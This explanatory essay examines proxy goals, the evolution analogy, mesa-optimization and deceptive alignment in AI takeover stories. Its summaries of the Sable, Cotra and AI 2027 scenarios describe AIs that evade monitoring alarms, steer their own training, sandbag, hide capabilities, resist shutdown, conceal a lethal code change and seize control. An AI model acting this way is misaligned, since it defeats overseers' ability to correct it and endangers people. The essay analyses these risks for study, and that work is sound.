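# Proxy Goals and the Evolution Analogy in Stories of AI Takeover

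## Proxies, fitness and training: the background

A takeover story is a scenario, fictional or forecast, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. It has to explain why the systems would want something that sets them against people, since hardly anyone plans to build them that way. One common explanation starts from human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people mostly want sweet food, sex, company and the good opinion of their neighbours. Those things went along with leaving descendants in the past, and people still want them even where they no longer do. Similarly, an AI that developers reward for one result might come to want something else that usually accompanied that result in training.

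A want of this kind is a proxy goal, meaning something a system values for its own sake because pursuing it was correlated with success in the process that shaped the system. Researchers disagree about whether AI training produces proxy goals as evolution did, and about how dangerous they would be. Much of the disagreement depends on how the two processes work in detail.

### Selection, fitness and "adaptation-executers"

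According to *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990), natural selection needs only four conditions: organisms reproduce, offspring inherit their parents' design, designs vary, and the differences between designs cause some to reproduce faster than others. Over enough generations, the designs that reproduce faster replace the rest. Selection has no foresight because it acts only on existing variants, according to how well they reproduced in past conditions.

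Fitness is the biologist's measure of that success. Counting only an animal's own offspring misses part of it, because relatives carry many of the same genes. An animal that helps its sister raise extra young also spreads copies of its own genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's own offspring and adds its effect on the offspring of relatives, weighted by relatedness (one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling, one-eighth for a cousin). Under Hamilton's rule, if helping means the helper has c fewer offspring and a relative of relatedness r has b more, selection favours the help when rb > c. An animal that forgoes one offspring to help a full sibling therefore spreads more copies of its genes if the sibling gains more than two.

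Hamilton also subtracted any offspring that an animal owes to the special help of those around it, since they are credited to the helper and would otherwise count twice. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend that subtraction against biologists who prefer a measure that adds the received help back in. They say that selection leads organisms to appear *as if* designed to maximize fitness, and that even this is an approximation.

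Tooby and Cosmides think people move too easily from the true claim that selection tends to increase fitness to the false claim that organisms try to increase their fitness. An organism gets its genes at conception, from a process that had no information about the life ahead of it. It inherits and runs mechanisms that worked in past conditions, such as tastes, fears and attachments. These still promote its fitness only if the present happens to resemble the past in the relevant ways. Where animals do pursue goals, the goals are things like staying warm or protecting an infant, and the animal need not represent the spread of its genes. Tooby and Cosmides call such organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the phrase in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, where he describes human taste buds as adapted to a world of near-starvation,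 apples and roast rabbit, although people now have cheap chocolate.

Austin Hughes wrote in 1987 that past advantage is a weak explanation of present behaviour, and that any biological explanation of a widespread behaviour must rest on what the behaviour contributes to inclusive fitness now. Tooby and Cosmides answer that present conditions came too late to have shaped the design of animals alive today, and that where behaviour does match present fitness, the match itself needs explaining. The comparison with AI depends on little more than their point about causes, which is hard to dispute.

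### Sweetness without energy

Sugar supplies energy, which was scarce for most of human history. Ancestors who liked sweet things ate more ripe fruit and did somewhat better as a result, so the taste for sweetness spread. It is now inborn. Human newborns, like those of most mammals, respond to a sweet taste with pleased faces and sucking, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*.

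Other species give some reason to think that selection favours a taste for sugar in animals that benefit from it. Birds descend from meat-eating dinosaurs that had no essential need for carbohydrates, and they lack a gene for half of the receptor that mammals use to taste sugar. Yet hummingbirds, which feed on nectar, have a strong liking for sugar. *The avian taste system* links the recovered ability to taste sugar in such birds to mutations in the receptor for savoury tastes.

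A receptor on the tongue and a liking for whatever triggers it spread among human ancestors. While sugar was nearly the only thing that triggered the receptor, seeking sweetness also meant getting energy. Chemists later made sucralose. *Sweet Taste Adaptation to Sugars, Sucralose, and Their Blends* reports that it binds to the same pocket of the receptor as table sugar and is about 600 times as sweet. A trace of it therefore sweetens a drink while adding practically none of the energy that explains why the taste exists. Learning this does not spoil the pleasure. People who choose a diet drink generally know that it contains no sugar, and many choose it for that reason.

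The example is slightly more complicated than it looks, because selection seems to have left humans with more than one proxy for energy, and sucralose satisfies one of them. *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing* reviews a brain-imaging study by Frank and colleagues in which people could not tell matched solutions of sugar and sucralose apart, but only the sugar activated dopamine regions of the midbrain involved in reward. Frank and colleagues suggested that sugar engages mechanisms beyond the sweet receptor.

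The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that animals can respond more strongly to an artificial object than to the natural one, and called such objects supernormal stimuli. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. They responded more strongly to a red knitting needle with three white bands than to a lifelike model of the parent's head.

### How developers make a language model

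A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next. Developers start with random parameters and a very large body of human writing. In this first stage, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in that writing, and an error score called the loss measures how little probability it gave to the word the author wrote.

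Gradient descent turns the error into changes. For each parameter, the method works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much, and then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the full list of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes (one per parameter) and η is a small step size. Developers repeat this step many times on fresh text, changing only the parameters. Nobody writes facts, skills or goals into the network by hand. Any it has exist because parameter settings that lowered the loss also produced them.

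Pretraining produces a model that will continue almost any kind of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing gradient descent on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as helpful answers to questions. The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries out answers, each answer receives a score called reward, and further updates to the parameters make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model trained to predict which answers human raters prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right or a program passes its tests. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, list these stages as typical of frontier systems and add that developers intend some of them to shape a model's values.

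Earlier stages of training can have effects that later stages do not erase. Brown and Young trained small agents to find one coloured shape in a maze, then retrained copies of them to find a second. The retrained copies kept some preference for features of the first shape, even features that the second lacked. Small maze agents are very different from language models, but the result is a reason not to assume that the last stage of training overwrites everything before it.

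*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares gradient descent to a selective force that strengthens patterns of parameters that reduce error and weakens others, much as natural selection refines traits in a population. The comparison is loose in that natural selection acts on a population whose members differ largely by chance, whereas gradient descent computes an improvement to a single network.

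### When the goal and the reward come apart

Two different faults can leave an AI pursuing the wrong thing, and it is easy to run them together.

One problem is a badly written reward, which researchers call misspecified to the extent that it departs from what the designer wants. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives an example in which the fault lay entirely in the scoring. An RL agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

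Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is always correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, apply the term to a system that stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended. The new situation usually involves a distribution shift, a change to circumstances unlike those in training. Researchers call such circumstances out of distribution.

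Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced the effect on purpose. They trained models on 1,266 four-option maths problems in which the correct answer was always A. Wrong answers were never rewarded, but a model could earn full reward by always choosing A. The letter was a training correlate, a feature that tends to accompany high reward without being what the trainers want. The researchers then shifted the distribution by testing the models on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A about 99 percent of the time and got roughly 26 percent right, about what guessing would give. When trained with shuffled answers, the same model got about 67 percent right.

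The models had not simply lost their ability to do maths. In the next larger Qwen model, an AI judge found that on about two-thirds of the test problems the written reasoning supported the correct answer while the model picked a wrong option. A cruder check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, gave a figure of 19 percent. Goal misgeneralization differs from an ordinary breakdown because the system stays competent. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view of its surroundings upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. It had failed to generalize, but it was not pursuing any goal. The lopsided training did not lead every model to favour the letter A. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy, while Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 to 31 percent.

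The repairs also differ. A designer could fix the boat by rewriting its score. Mishra and colleagues had nothing to correct in their reward, so they could only change the examples. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers restored some models but left others still leaning towards A. The human sweet tooth is more like the case of the maths models. Fitness depended on descendants and kin, and sweetness was only correlated with it. Sucralose breaks that correlation, as shuffling the answers did for the models.

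Choosing option A is a habit, though, and calling it a want would be a stretch. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, behaviour in the new setting need only be consistent with some other goal, which the system need not represent internally or desire. Takeover stories require more than this. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that capable systems will increasingly plan towards outcomes they represent internally and, other things equal, will be more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. They expect varied training to remove many, but not all, of the goals that correlate with reward by accident. Many real tasks require acquiring resources, for example, so training could reinforce resource acquisition as a goal, much as humans evolved a desire for social approval.

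### Evolution as analogy and evolution as forecast

The analogy discussed so far, between evolution and a training run, could hold for a single AI with no rivals. It is independent of the claim that AIs will literally evolve by competing with one another. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that companies and armed forces will adopt and copy whichever AI systems compete best, and that the systems that spread will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and indifferent to people. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that people direct this selection with foresight and can favour traits like docility, which makes it more like the domestication of animals than evolution in the wild. They do agree that superintelligent AIs that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

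## What proxy goals do in stories of AI takeover

Most detailed takeover stories follow one AI, running as many copies, whose goals come from its training rather than from competition among machines. The best known is the story of Sable, which fills Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A proxy goal drives the plot at the start but much less by the end, even though the book uses sucralose to illustrate how training goes astray.

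### Sable

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the story opens as a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, a reasoning model with a humanlike long-term memory. Sable thinks in lists of numbers instead of words, and it performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic has trained it on games, hard problems and challenges that involve deception, which has strengthened its tendencies to seek knowledge and use resources efficiently.

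Galvanic then runs Sable for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing). It gives Sable a list of mathematical problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved when the book came out. Sable puts about 13,000 parallel lines of thought on the mathematics and uses the rest of its capacity to acquire knowledge and improve its own methods of thinking. This is the first time that what Sable wants differs from what its makers intended. The difference doesn't look sinister, and is similar to a student reading around the subject when told to do the exercises.

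Galvanic has also trained Sable not to escape and set alarms to catch thoughts about escaping. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the notes to a video version, makes clear that the company had checked these safeguards against earlier models. An hour into the run, Sable has thought so much about how to think that the language and content of its reasoning have both changed, and the alarms don't go off. This distribution shift disables the safeguards but leaves Sable's drives unchanged. With its inhibitions weakened, Sable recognises that it could accomplish more if it escaped.

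Sable knows that in the morning Galvanic will apply gradient descent to the thinking that produced its answers. So it repeats certain thoughts while solving a few modest problems, and the update strengthens those thoughts in every later copy. It holds back a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis because the proof would attract attention. Galvanic releases the model to corporate customers, and the copies begin to cooperate. They steal Sable's parameters, acquire computers and money, sabotage rival AI projects and arrange the release of an engineered virus that gives its victims cancer. The survivors depend on Sable for cures and on its robots for labour.

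For most of the story, Sable avoids making itself much smarter because gradient descent would change its goals. It cannot ensure that a successor would share its goals, the same problem Galvanic had when it trained Sable. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to rewrite itself without changing its goals. It becomes a superintelligence and turns the Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and probes. Any people it has not killed deliberately die from the heat or the loss of sunlight.

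Sable's drives for knowledge and efficiency explain why it spent the night studying. They explain the ending only loosely, since almost any large ambition would require computers, factories and probes. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say the story shows that AI is liable to have "weird and unintended preferences", and the plot does not depend on what those are. In the book's coda they say that only the ending is a prediction, and that Sable's design and strategy are illustrations.

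If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* adds that the story deliberately uses an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped to superintelligence. The first step in that version needs no proxy goal, because Sable would be doing as it was told.

### What the developers reward and what the AI learns

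Ajeya Cotra (2022) tells an older and more openly schematic story in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. A company called Magma trains a model, Alex, to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and images, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning to reward Alex for solving puzzles, winning games, writing clean code and giving answers that human evaluators judge true and helpful, and to penalise any bad behaviour it catches. Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce them, and that companies take only obvious precautions against a takeover. She thinks the story is very unlikely to happen in exactly this form.

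Alex's evaluators make systematic mistakes. Cotra asks the reader to imagine the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would earn more reward by hiding or softening the discovery than by reporting it plainly. Magma's staff presumably make similar mistakes. A model that is always honest and obedient therefore scores a little worse than one that looks honest and obedient while exploiting the evaluators' errors. Cotra expects training to favour the second model, whose strategy she calls "playing the training game".

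Cotra leaves open why Alex plays the training game. Alex may simply want reward. It would then differ from a person with a sweet tooth, because it would pursue the measure of success itself, which Tooby and Cosmides say selection did not build animals to do. Or Alex may have a mixture of other wants, as humans do, and here Cotra draws the comparison with evolution. Early in training, a drive to help people would raise Alex's reward, but so would a drive to understand the world or to finish tasks quickly. Once Alex understands that it is in training, it can serve any of these drives by playing the training game, so they all produce the same behaviour and reward cannot favour one over another. The argument depends on Alex already planning for the long term by that stage, because a model that merely enjoyed finishing tasks quickly would have no reason to hide it.

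AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's narrative forecast from April 2025, is much more specific. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a model called Agent-4 mainly by rewarding it for succeeding at difficult, varied tasks in large teams of copies of itself. A small part of the training concerns honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable subjects, the graders cannot tell honest claims from ones that merely look honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to write code that works, spot problems quickly and budget its computing power well. It also has deeper drives to gain knowledge and power.

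The forecast also describes how a means turns into an end. Agent-4's predecessor, Agent-3, begins as a helpful assistant and gathers information and resources in order to help. Reasoning each time about how the gathering helps uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes that step. The model keeps gathering information and resources, now as an end in itself. This mechanism is more specific than any in the other stories, but the forecast presents it as speculation about the psychology of language models.

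The desires for knowledge and resources that drive Sable and Agent-4 are unusual proxy goals. A taste for sweetness tracked energy in one kind of environment, but knowledge and resources help with almost every task in almost every environment, which is why researchers call them instrumentally convergent goals. This makes them easy to learn through reward but hard to recognise as proxies, because an AI that wanted something else entirely would also seek them as a means.

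### When the difference shows

Alex's behaviour in the laboratory doesn't reveal its goals. Magma then connects many copies to the internet and sets them to research. They improve computer chips, AI software and Magma's profits, which lets Magma run more and better copies. Cotra compares Magma's staff to someone from 1700 watching a speeded-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The staff can't judge particular decisions, so they reward Alex on crude signs such as rising profits. Eventually the copies are powerful enough that seizing control would serve their goals better than continuing to please people. If Alex wants reward, it would take over the datacentre where Magma records its rewards, and if it wants something else, it would take over to be free of Magma's interference.

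In the first case, Alex's learning carries over successfully from the laboratory to the world, and Alex keeps trying to get as much reward as it can. Cotra therefore thinks that larger models, which usually cope better with new situations, would make this danger worse. She also thinks that catching an early attempt would not help much, because if Magma penalises a failed coup, Alex learns to wait until a coup cannot fail.

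In AI 2027, no single event reveals the AI's real goals. Agent-4 does most of what OpenBrain asks. Researchers become suspicious when they find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes the copies better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. In the "race" ending, one of two, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of the American government and strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and a joint successor replaces them both. In 2030 that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

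The reader sees what Agent-4's drives amount to only afterwards. Datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. Creatures bred from humans, as different from people as corgis are from wolves, sit in something like offices, reading the results and approving of them. They are there because they satisfy some of Agent-4's drives. They are the closest thing to sucralose in any of these stories, because human approval went along with good work during training and the creatures supply approval without the humans.

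*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, reworks the plot so that OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it and Agent-4 does not accept being shut down. The story introduces Agent-4 with long-term goals at odds with its makers' and goes straight to its tactics. Expecting OpenBrain to catch it, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its parameters, which gives it computers, a possible ally and an alibi.

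The concrete proxy goal belongs to a lesser model, Neuro-2. A hospital network asks it to update the software that dispenses drugs. To make the code faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check, knowing this could cause overdoses, and tells nobody. Four intensive-care patients die. Speed usually goes along with good code, but Neuro-2 puts it ahead of what the hospital wanted the code for. This is the most believable proxy goal in the four stories, but it does not lead to a takeover.

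### Changing the motive

| Story | What the developers reward | What the AI comes to want | What exposes the gap | With a different motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Success at games, deception challenges and hard problems | Knowledge and efficiency, plus unspecified "weird" preferences | A new way of thinking that the safeguards miss | Takeover survives, but the night of study may not |
| Alex (Cotra) | Whatever evaluators judge to be good | Reward, or other wants left over from early training | Release into the world, where people lose track of events | Takeover survives, and Cotra tells it both ways |
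| Agent-4 (AI 2027) | Success at hard tasks and the appearance of honesty | Working code, knowledge, influence | No single event, though its design for Agent-5 settles the matter | Takeover survives, but the world afterwards looks different |
| Agent-4 (AI Futures Project, 2026) | Much the same | Long-term goals at odds with its makers' | The prospect of shutdown | Takeover attempt survives |

The 2026 story is a rough experiment on this point. It keeps an Agent-4 that wants something other than what its makers want, and changes mainly how close the rivals are and whether Agent-4 would resist shutdown. It attributes most of its differences from AI 2027 to those two changes, so circumstances shaped the plot more than the particular goal did.

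AI in Context changed how Sable works. Their Sable reasons in ordinary text, runs as separate copies, and retrains itself directly instead of planting thoughts for Galvanic to reinforce. They wanted to show that the risk does not depend on a major technical breakthrough.

Not every proxy goal could be substituted, because some do not lead to takeover, even in the stories themselves. In AI 2027, Agent-3 wants to look good to OpenBrain and will distort the truth to do so. This proxy for good work is harmful, but Agent-3 still does its job and does not scheme against OpenBrain. Agent-4's copies, by contrast, collectively understand that they want something OpenBrain does not, and they scheme to get it. A single copy does not mind being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself, much as a company does.

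Cotra also considers motives that might prevent a takeover. An Alex that truly wanted to empower people might leave them in charge, and she grants that training could produce one, but she argues that nothing in the training specially favours it. She also responds to the argument that few humans are psychopaths, so few AIs should be willing to do great harm for their own ends. She replies that the copies of Alex live under the near-total control of a group that does not share their values, and that people in that position would not have to be psychopaths to rebel. This reply assumes that the copies have interests that such control frustrates, and a model that wanted only to do well on its current task would have little reason to rebel.

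A takeover story needs an AI whose goals extend beyond its current task, conflict with human control, and include too little concern for people to hold it back. The evolution analogy gives a reason to expect goals that the developers did not choose, but not, by itself, goals of this particular kind. In the stories, these goals mostly come from the assumption that the AI is a capable planner with long-term aims.

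### Naming the want

A story that names the AI's proxy goal makes an extra claim that could be false. The AI 2027 team acknowledged this. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), the team's notes on what goals their AIs might have, lists six possible sources of goals, including the developers' written rules, the developers' intentions, reward, and the mixture of tropes and moral ideas that a model might absorb from its reading, including science fiction about AI. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely each source was to matter a good deal in a model like Agent-3. Each person's estimates can add up to more than 100 percent because several sources may matter at once.

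The three gave 50, 80 and 50 percent for proxies, including instrumentally convergent goals, and 50, 5 and 20 percent for reward. They had worked together on the same scenario, yet their estimates for reward differed by up to a factor of ten, which suggests how little evidence any of them had. The estimates for proxies cover the whole category, so the particular set of drives in AI 2027 must be a good deal less likely than 50 to 80 percent. Kokotajlo also gives the main objection to the whole category, which is that the goals developers intend would earn high reward in training too, so an explanation is needed for why a model would learn some substitute.

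An advantage of naming a proxy is that developers can test for it long before any AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. Kokotajlo supposes that Agent-3 learned to use a computer by playing thousands of video games, most of which display a score. It might come to like seeing such numbers rise. A developer could then add a score counter to the program it uses for office messages and see whether it neglects its work to raise the score. Sable's night of study suggests a similar test, since a developer can measure how much computing a model spends on the assigned problem and how much on other things. If trained models generally showed no such leanings, the stories with named drives would seem less plausible.

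A story that doesn't specify what the AI wants is more likely to be right than one that does, because it covers every case the specific stories cover and many more. It is also much harder to refute. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the book's position as being that an AI's preferences may be as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail. Finding, or failing to find, any particular preference would then be only weak evidence against that position.

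Yudkowsky and Soares defend their vagueness with a comparison to the chess program Stockfish. We can predict that Stockfish will beat a human player without knowing which moves it will make. The comparison works well for Sable's tactics but less well for its goals, because everyone knows Stockfish's goal and that it conflicts with the other player's. Being as confident about an AI with unknown goals requires the separate claim that almost any goal it might have would be bad for people. Yudkowsky and Soares do make that claim in the book, but the story only illustrates it and adds no support.

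Cotra recognises that researchers cannot safely test what a model would do if humanity really were vulnerable to it. If they train out bad behaviour and stop finding any, the model may have become safe, or it may have learned what they look for. Parts of her story can still be checked, especially the claim that models will knowingly exploit their graders' mistakes.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet, and that by July agents were hacking other companies. Groups of them cooperated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources. AI systems have now escaped and gathered resources, which a reader of the Sable story could once have dismissed as plot devices. Their motive is less clear, because an AI that wanted reward and an AI with a leftover drive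 to complete tasks would both cheat, and both would find extra computers useful.

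## The case that training will repeat what evolution did

The takeover stories all assume that training leaves an AI with goals its developers did not choose. Writers have defended that assumption by pointing to human evolution for nearly twenty years. Their argument began as an explanation of why people like chocolate and use contraception and did not mention AI. Writers have since made the argument more confidently.

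### How the analogy reached AI

Yudkowsky asked in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) why natural selection had not simply made people want to spread their genes. Such a creature is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that food leads to descendants, and it would give up sweets if they stopped helping. He answered that for millions of years animals could not reason about distant consequences, so selection gave them brains that found certain immediate things, such as fatty food, rewarding. When some of their descendants became able to plan much later, the easy change was to use planning to pursue the rewards that already existed. A human engineer would have rebuilt the whole system around fitness, but natural selection can't redesign on that scale, so people ended up with many separate desires instead of one goal, which Yudkowsky called "a thousand shards of desire".

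In a June 2008 essay, now on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky called natural selection an accidental optimization process and people the "optimized optimizers" it made. He was comparing their speed. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection needs millions of years for a complex new design. But the later argument uses the same structure, in which one optimizer produces another.

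According to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, the website Arbital used the name "optimization daemons" in an article, probably from 2016, for optimizers that arise under heavy optimization pressure on some other system. Humans were the example. The worry was that a powerful AI might produce daemons of its own, as evolution produced humans.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) moved the AI to humanity's place in the evolution analogy and dropped the word "daemon", which they thought made such a system sound too human. They call a training method such as gradient descent a base optimizer, and what it selects for the base objective. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and what it pursues is its mesa-objective. Evolution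 is then a base optimizer whose base objective is roughly inclusive fitness, and a human brain is a mesa-optimizer with objectives of its own. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They rest their case on separate arguments about machine learning.

Yudkowsky and Soares relied on the analogy more heavily in 2025. Chapter 4 of their book, "You Don't Get What You Train For", uses evolution as its main cautionary tale, and *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from their institute, MIRI, makes the same comparison in a paragraph. The analogy has since become a standard illustration. In *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), lecture notes for undergraduates, Hanada claims no originality, explains mesa-optimizers, and then gives humans as "a famous example".

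### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. The outer process, whether natural selection or gradient descent, selects on results only.
2. Many different inner drives would give the same results in training.
3. The process keeps whichever of those drives it finds first or most easily, and this is seldom a drive towards the target itself.
4. New circumstances, especially new abilities and technologies, make the drives lead to different results.

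If all four hold, a system trained for one thing will probably end up pursuing another once its circumstances change.

Hubinger and colleagues write the first premise as a pair of equations:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's parameters and π_θ is the way a network with those parameters behaves. In the second equation, the network behaves in whatever way does best by its own objective, O_mesa. In the first, training picks the parameters whose behaviour does best by the trainers' objective, O_base. The network's own objective affects training only through behaviour, so training has no way to prefer a good objective to a bad one that produces the same behaviour. (The equations assume that the network is perfect at pursuing its objective, which is a simplification.)

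In an example from the same paper, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and an agent gets reward when the lamp is on. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can. Anyone who studied the timing of the rewards could work out that they come from the lamp, but training scores only the pressing, so this information doesn't help it distinguish the two agents.

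Yudkowsky and Soares give an example from real chatbots in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers trained chatbots partly on users' approval, and the chatbots seem to have acquired a drive to flatter people, including people at risk of psychosis. A chatbot with a drive to help would have stopped flattering them. This is a fair example of selection on results but a weaker example of a proxy goal, because the approval did reward flattery. Much of the fault lay in the scoring, as it did with the boat that circled the lagoon.

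For the second premise, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until the agent is put in a maze with blue doors. They argue that because only one objective is right, and many wrong ones would score just as well in training, most high-scoring systems will have a wrong objective. This argument proves little on its own, because it treats all the candidate objectives as equally likely. Training is more likely to produce some solutions than others, simple ones in particular, as they point out in the same paper. A great deal therefore depends on which drives training produces most easily, which is the subject of the third premise.

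Squirrels hoard nuts out of an innate compulsion and may have no idea that winter is coming. In principle, a squirrel could store nuts as part of a plan to survive and breed, and it would probably do the job better. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a handful of studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts they hid, apparently mostly because they forgot where they had put them. But such a plan needs a brain that understands winter, food and mating and how they are connected, and squirrels had to survive winters before they could evolve one. Hubinger and colleagues make the point in terms of computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Evolution in effect did that computation in advance, by producing children who feel pain when they stub their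 toes.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason that does not depend on biology. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter given the current state of the others, so a component that is useful only in combination with several others tends to develop late. A network that pursues a proxy must be able to predict how its actions affect the proxy, and one that pursues the real target must also know how the proxy affects the target. They therefore expect networks to become competent at pursuing proxies first, and only afterwards, "possibly", to become better aligned.

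The argument requires the proxy goal to last through training, and it might not. Yudkowsky allowed in 2007 that another billion years of natural selection might turn people into true fitness maximizers, like the aliens in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*. Gradient descent is much faster than natural selection, so developers might keep training until the proxy is gone. Defenders answer with what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system plays Cotra's training game in order to keep the goals it has. This may happen, but the human case doesn't support it, because our ancestors didn't know about natural selection and so could not have been trying to protect their goals from it.

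The best examples for the fourth premise are human. Contraceptives let people have sex without having children, and sucralose lets them taste sweetness without getting energy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small difference in the ancestral environment between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one after "a technological upgrade". Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the floor is the easiest place to find dust, so the robot cleans well. Later it discovers that it can get dust from the soil in a potted plant. The robot only came across its new option, whereas people invented theirs to get more of what they already wanted. If an AI resembles people in this respect, it will cause its own distribution shift as it becomes more capable, and developers can't prevent that by choosing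 where to use it.

### Why the system has to pursue something

Proxies do little harm in a creature that cannot plan. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that beavers plug holes when they hear running water and ignore a visible leak that researchers have made silent. This rule is a crude proxy for keeping the dam intact, but when it fails in unusual conditions, the result is only a leaky dam. People can plan, and they built an industry to satisfy their taste for sweetness. The argument therefore depends on a system that can work out for itself how to achieve its goals, and mesa-optimization is the most precise account of such a system.

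Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because the person who designed it did the searching. Most organisms are more like the cap. Plants, for example, follow responses that natural selection has tuned for them. Humans do search. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of a person who opens a fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution instilled the hunger but not this specific behaviour, which the person worked out.

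Whether training will produce systems like this depends partly on how varied the tasks are. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model in which training has a fixed budget of optimization power, P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the range of behaviours still in contention. The system will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training can spend its whole budget tuning responses in advance, and then each situation gets P/N bits. Or it can spend f(x) bits on producing a system that does x bits of searching of its own in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets

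(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and producing a system that can do 20 bits of searching uses 400 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, tuned responses get 100 bits each and the searching system gets 60 + 20 = 80, so tuned responses do better. With 100 kinds of situation, tuned responses get 10 bits each and the searching system gets 6 + 20 = 26. Search becomes more useful as tasks become more varied, and companies want AI that can do almost anything.

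"Risks from Learned Optimization" admits that its model makes questionable assumptions, and it also gives reasons why training may not produce a system that searches. Simple tasks such as tic-tac-toe need only a few rules. A penalty on slow computation favours ready-made responses. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a complete search procedure if half of one is worth nothing. The paper, published in 2019, held that tuned responses suited most existing models better than search did, and that no system of the time was a dangerous mesa-optimizer. MIRI argues that this has been changing, and says that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, planned further ahead and pursued its tasks more tenaciously than earlier language models.

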